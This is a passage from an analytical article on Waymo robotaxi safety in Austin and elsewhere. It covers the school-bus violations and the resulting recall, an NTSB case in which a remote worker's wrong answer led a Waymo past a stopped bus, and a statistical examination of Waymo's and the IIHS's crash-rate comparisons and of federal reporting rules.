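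A more serious problem is that Waymos in Austin repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop when a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The Tribune reported in March 2026 that the school district's police had issued Waymo 25 tickets since the previous August, and that the company had paid them all on time. Travis Pickford, the force's assistant chief, said "the Waymos were not learning," whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

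When district officials met Waymo in November 2025, the company at first rejected their view that its cars endangered students, according to Pickford. It also refused to suspend service during pick-up and drop-off hours. Waymo updated its software that month, but the district counted five violations in November and another on 1 December, CBT News reported. In one case the district described, a Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district wrote to Waymo that its updates were "clearly not working as intended", as quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

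Waymo then filed a recall. Peña said that holding high safety standards "means recognizing when our behavior should be better", The Washington Times reported. The company also collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise the buses' signals.

Pickford's comparison with human drivers is only partly fair. A ticket to one Waymo should in principle lead to a correction in all of them, so 25 tickets look like one driver ignoring 24 warnings. But Waymo's large fleet drove all day and met far more buses than any person does. A proper comparison would count violations per stopped bus for both Waymos and human drivers.

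A case from 12 January 2026, which also involved Waymo's remote staff, shows why that matters. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus.

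The Waymo sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed the bus while the Waymo waited. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers.

The Waymo's software did better than those five drivers until a worker gave it the wrong answer. Peña told senators three weeks later that such answers were "just one additional input", but in this case the answer seems to have determined what the car did. The investigators have not determined a probable cause or explained why the worker got it wrong. A software update might not have prevented this violation unless it made the car override the worker's answer or stop requesting one. The same weakness would matter in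 a standoff if a worker misread the street and told a car in the wrong lane that it was in the right one.

In November 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 Waymos. Most of the incidents NHTSA had found happened after Waymo finished the update in November 2025 (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus tickets since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

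Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. Waymo's claim is about tickets rather than violations, and schools were closed for part of the period. But school was in session for more than five months between March and early November, and at the pace of the previous autumn and winter, Austin's police alone would have written between 10 and 20 tickets in that time. If the police kept checking the buses' cameras as before, the cars did improve. Pickford was right that the tickets hadn't changed the cars' behavior by March, and any later improvement was probably due more to the recall and the federal investigations than to the fines.

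### Who could have been cited for the turn

If the first Waymo turned into the wrong lane as Dowling described, the ticket would have gone to Waymo as the authorisation holder. The Cybercab and the second Waymo had apparently broken no rule. Neither Dowling nor anyone riding in the Waymo could have been cited for the standoff.

Texas law requires drivers to keep to the right half of a two-way road and to make right turns close to the right-hand kerb. Drivers who have to go around an obstruction are exempt if they give way to oncoming traffic. Roadworks or a parked van might therefore have excused the Waymo for crossing the line, but not for blocking the Cybercab.

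A police officer on the scene would have had the simplest evidence, a car standing on the wrong side of the road, but no report mentions an officer or a ticket. Afterwards, police would have had to rely on Dowling's word and his two photographs. The school district could gather evidence much more easily, because its buses carry cameras that film any vehicle passing an extended stop arm.

The best evidence would be data the companies hold, from the Waymo's recording device and the Cybercab's cameras, which may have filmed the whole turn from the front. Tesla gives police such data only in response to a legal demand such as a warrant or subpoena, which is a lot of work for a minor traffic offence. The footage may also be gone, because the Model Y robotaxi saves its recordings automatically after a collision or a police stop, and a standoff doesn't count as either.

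Anyone who saw the turn, including Dowling, could have complained to the state's motor vehicle department, but would have had to argue that Waymo's cars were likely to cause serious injury. A single turn that ended with three cars stopped would be weak evidence of that, though several such turns into faster traffic would make the case stronger.

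## What Waymo's crash record says about an incident without a crash

The statistic that Alvarez contrasted with the standoff, 95% fewer serious-injury crashes over 271 million miles, matches Waymo's safety page. Waymo's cars drove those miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo says that average human drivers would have had 55 more crashes that seriously injured or killed someone over that distance.

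The percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and that Waymo had three, apparently one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Chance matters with a count this small. The usual 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify injuries as serious and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two more such crashes would still leave a reduction of 91%.

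### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile. The method only matches areas, although Quartz (2026) described the human drivers as travelling identical routes. It also can't adjust for the time of day.

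Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This is fair because the mileage total includes both cars' miles.

People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, assuming that 32% go unreported. It reports an 82% reduction in these crashes, which would be about 74% without the correction. The serious-injury figure has no such correction, so if anything it understates the reduction.

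The human drivers in the benchmark include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so the figure doesn't show that a Waymo drives better than a careful, sober person. Because the comparison covers only surface streets, the incidents that led California to ban Waymo from its freeways couldn't have changed the figure, even if someone had been hurt.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, checked Waymo's record with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four cities. They relied on Waymo for the mileage, and two of them had previously written a checklist of research methods with Waymo's researchers, but they selected and classified the crashes themselves.

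The crash reports came from a database that NHTSA keeps under its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The database had 1,692 records for the period, but many were duplicates, and only 977 incidents were distinct. The researchers removed incidents that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or happened while a person was driving, along with two that had no usable description. That left 736.

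Waymo had 488 of the 736 crashes, Cruise had 141, Zoox had 53 and other companies had 54, and the automation was in use in all of them. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) is wrong to attribute all 736 to Waymo and to say that only 64 happened in autonomous mode. The 64 are Waymo's police-reportable crashes with no human driver in the car.

During the study period, companies had to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They always answered yes if an airbag had inflated. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers treated the injury as unlikely to have led to a police report. At least two of the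 three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They coded 80 crashes as "yes" and 79 as "maybe", and counted all 159, or 22% of the total, as police-reportable. Waymo had 89 of these, including the 64 without a human driver.

Dividing 64 crashes by 50 million miles gives 1.28 per million miles. If that is 68% below the human rate, the human rate must be 1.28 ÷ 0.32, or about 4. The police data give 4.06, from 901,525 crash involvements over 222 billion miles. The results for each city, again without freeways, were:

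| City | Driverless Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

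Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix than human drivers did, which could have distorted the total. But applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles in that city gives about 192 expected crashes, so the reduction would still be 67%.

The result depends much more on how the researchers coded the crashes. Driverless Waymos had 372 reported crashes of any size, or 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate for police-reported crashes. Only 25 of them were coded as a definite "yes", and counting those alone would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human one.

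Some of the reports mention police involvement, which allows a rough check of the researchers' count. Police are mentioned in 16% of the crashes coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". The total is about 180 crashes, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would still leave its rate 64% below the human rate.

Fourteen of the 64 crashes caused injuries, which is 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had. In another seven, it was unclear whether anyone had been hurt. If someone had been hurt in all seven, the reduction would still be at least 72%. Part of the difference is because 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside to injure.

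The two studies' crash rates for human drivers can differ widely. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give about 1.3 per million miles and Waymo gives 6.7. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its cars use most. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in both studies, but how many fewer depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with.

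### Austin's two crashes

Austin was the only city in the study where Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate. The difference is 4% in the IIHS press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and 3% in the paper, apparently because of rounding. Waymo had two police-reportable crashes there in 555,000 driverless miles, and human drivers would have had 1.93 over the same distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate, and with one more, it would have been 55% higher.

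Two crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's crash rate precisely. If the true average over that distance were 0.24 crashes, the chance of two or more would be only 2.5%. If it were 7.22, the chance of two or fewer would be only 2.5%. Dividing both numbers by 0.555 million miles gives an exact 95% interval of 0.44 to 13.0 crashes per million miles. Waymo's crash rate could therefore have been anywhere from about one-eighth of the rate for Austin's human drivers to nearly four times that rate. The researchers judged that the Waymo wasn't the main contributor to either crash, and they counted neither as an injury crash.

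Waymo's own figures for Austin now cover 21.1 million miles, 38 times as many. Its cars had 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and no serious-injury crashes, where average drivers would have had three or four. If Waymos were as likely to have serious-injury crashes as human drivers, the chance of none over that distance would be about 3%.

### Head-on crashes

The crash record contains indirect evidence about wrong-lane turns. If Waymos often turned into oncoming traffic and the other car often failed to stop, there would be many head-on crashes. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated over the 271 million miles, and some of those probably happened because another driver crossed into the Waymo's lane. At most nine resulted from a Waymo being on the wrong side of the road, so such errors very rarely end in a head-on crash that severe.

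Waymo's advantage is much less certain for head-on crashes than for most other types. Waymos had nine with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that could easily be chance. The institute's study found three police-reportable head-on crashes where human drivers would have had about seven, which is also too few to be sure. For collisions between vehicles at junctions, the reduction was 95%. The reduction may be smaller for head-on crashes because even a very good driver can't do much about a car coming straight at it. Still, the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes doesn't show that Waymos make 95% fewer wrong-lane turns.

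These figures also don't separate the crashes Waymo caused from those other drivers caused. Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which Waymo cites, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. But a standoff without contact wouldn't normally lead to a claim either.

### What federal reporting leaves out

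The current version of the reporting rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. NHTSA described the same terms in a federal notice in May 2026. Under the order, a crash must involve a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company must report a crash if the driving system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before it began until it ended.

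The deadline for reporting a crash is five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. A crash with less damage goes into the report only if the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

Neither company had to report anything, because there was no contact. If the Waymo facing Dowling had rolled forward and scratched the Cybercab, Waymo would have had to report it, however small the scratch. Tesla would have had to report it only if the damage probably exceeded $1,000, because its car was the one hit.

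According to the federal filing reprinted in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-PACE) was involved in a crash*, a Waymo in Atlanta turned left into a one-way street in October 2026 and stopped for a pickup truck coming the wrong way. The pickup then turned right, and its trailer hit the side of the stationary Waymo. A passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries, so Waymo had to report the crash within five days. The Waymo, like Dowling's Cybercab, had stopped in front of a vehicle that shouldn't have been there. If the trailer had missed it, the order would not have required a report.

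Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out some crashes that the order covers. If a driver swerves around a stuck Waymo and hits a lamp post, Waymo has to report the crash when its car contributed or allegedly contributed to it. But the safety page counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. Waymo applies the same rule to the human benchmark, so the comparison is fair, but it could miss some of the harm that a badly stopped car causes.

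NHTSA can act without a crash. According to the order, it may open an investigation after considering other incidents, and it investigated Waymo over school buses although no child in Austin had been hit, as The Texas Tribune reported. A video of a wrong-lane turn could contribute to an investigation. But the turn wouldn't add to any regular count, so nobody could tell from the federal data whether such turns were becoming more common.

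The institute is dissatisfied even with the crash data. Its president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues had to remove duplicate records and read the descriptions by hand, and companies had blacked out some descriptions entirely. The researchers want NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash, to separate remote driving from remote assistance, and to require mileage figures by month and place.

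Waymo's mileage is also growing quickly. In June, Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March, so its cars drove roughly 50 million more in the next three months, about as far as they drove in the whole period the institute studied. The proposed changes would make crash rates much easier to calculate, but they wouldn't add standoffs to the database.

### Local records of blocked streets

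Austin's incident log comes closest to counting blocked lanes. It sorts reports by type, including cars that block traffic, according to KVUE. Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) cites an entry from 19 October 2024 about a Waymo that partly blocked a junction near the university and stopped an escorted bus from getting through. The log had 248 entries from 2023 to spring 2026, according to The Austin Chronicle.

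The city's log probably misses most events. For 2024 it recorded two collisions involving driverless cars, while the Tribune counted just under two dozen Austin collisions in the federal data. Many of those were probably tiny scrapes, but if the city hears about so few collisions, it is unlikely to hear about most cars that block a lane for five minutes. The number of entries also depends on how many people know they can report a problem and do so.

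Parking tickets are a more reliable record, but they cover only what an officer or warden notices. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) reports that nine of Waymo's tickets in Austin were for double parking. Police also had a Waymo towed in January 2025 after it stopped partly across an active railway crossing. A resident complained that a Waymo had blocked a church car park for more than five minutes during Sunday services.

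California has two better sources. The state's count of stops in which remote staff helped a Waymo is much more complete than Austin's log, though many of those stops presumably didn't delay anyone. The state's new notices to manufacturers could also create a record of traffic violations that don't involve a crash. The state can use that record to revoke a company's permit, according to Motor1. But an officer has to see the violation or learn about it, so a standoff that clears in two minutes usually wouldn't lead to a notice.

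### Weighing injuries against delays

A rough calculation can compare the delay caused by stuck Waymos with the serious injuries avoided. Suppose a Waymo got stuck once every 10,000 miles and delayed other people by a total of one hour each time. Over 271 million miles, that would be about 27,000 hours, or roughly 490 hours for each serious-injury crash avoided. Most people would probably accept that, since the delay would be spread over many people and the injury could disable or kill someone. If a Waymo got stuck every 1,000 miles and delayed others by a total of ten hours each time, the delay would be about 49,000 hours, or more than five years, per serious-injury crash avoided. That would be much harder to accept, although the cars also prevented hundreds of crashes with less serious injuries.

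Both sets of numbers are invented, because nobody publishes how many hours other people lose to stuck robotaxis. Alvarez is probably right that the safety benefit is larger, but the crash figures measure only that benefit.

Crash statistics would also miss harm to a patient who got worse because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance. On the night in March when a Waymo blocked an ambulance, firefighters reported four or five more Waymos holding up ambulances at another junction, according to the Chronicle. City officials said the first blockage didn't affect patient care, so this kind of harm is possible but not established.

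Near misses are useful because they are more common than crashes and can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. If an update doubled the number of wrong-lane turns, the number of serious injuries might not change noticeably for years. Counting the turns would show the problem much sooner.

### Whether Tesla has comparable figures

There is no comparable crash rate for Tesla. It reports its robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, and Government Technology noted in March 2026 that the worst injury until then was "minor with hospitalization". But calculating a rate also requires mileage, and IIHS said in July that Waymo was the only company to publish its driverless miles. Tesla's mileage would have to exclude trips with a safety monitor in the car, because the monitor could have prevented some crashes.

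Average drivers on the streets Waymo uses in Austin have about 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Tesla would also need around 18 million driverless miles there without a serious-injury crash to show with reasonable confidence that its cars have a lower rate. It could show a difference in minor crashes much sooner, but only if it published the mileage.
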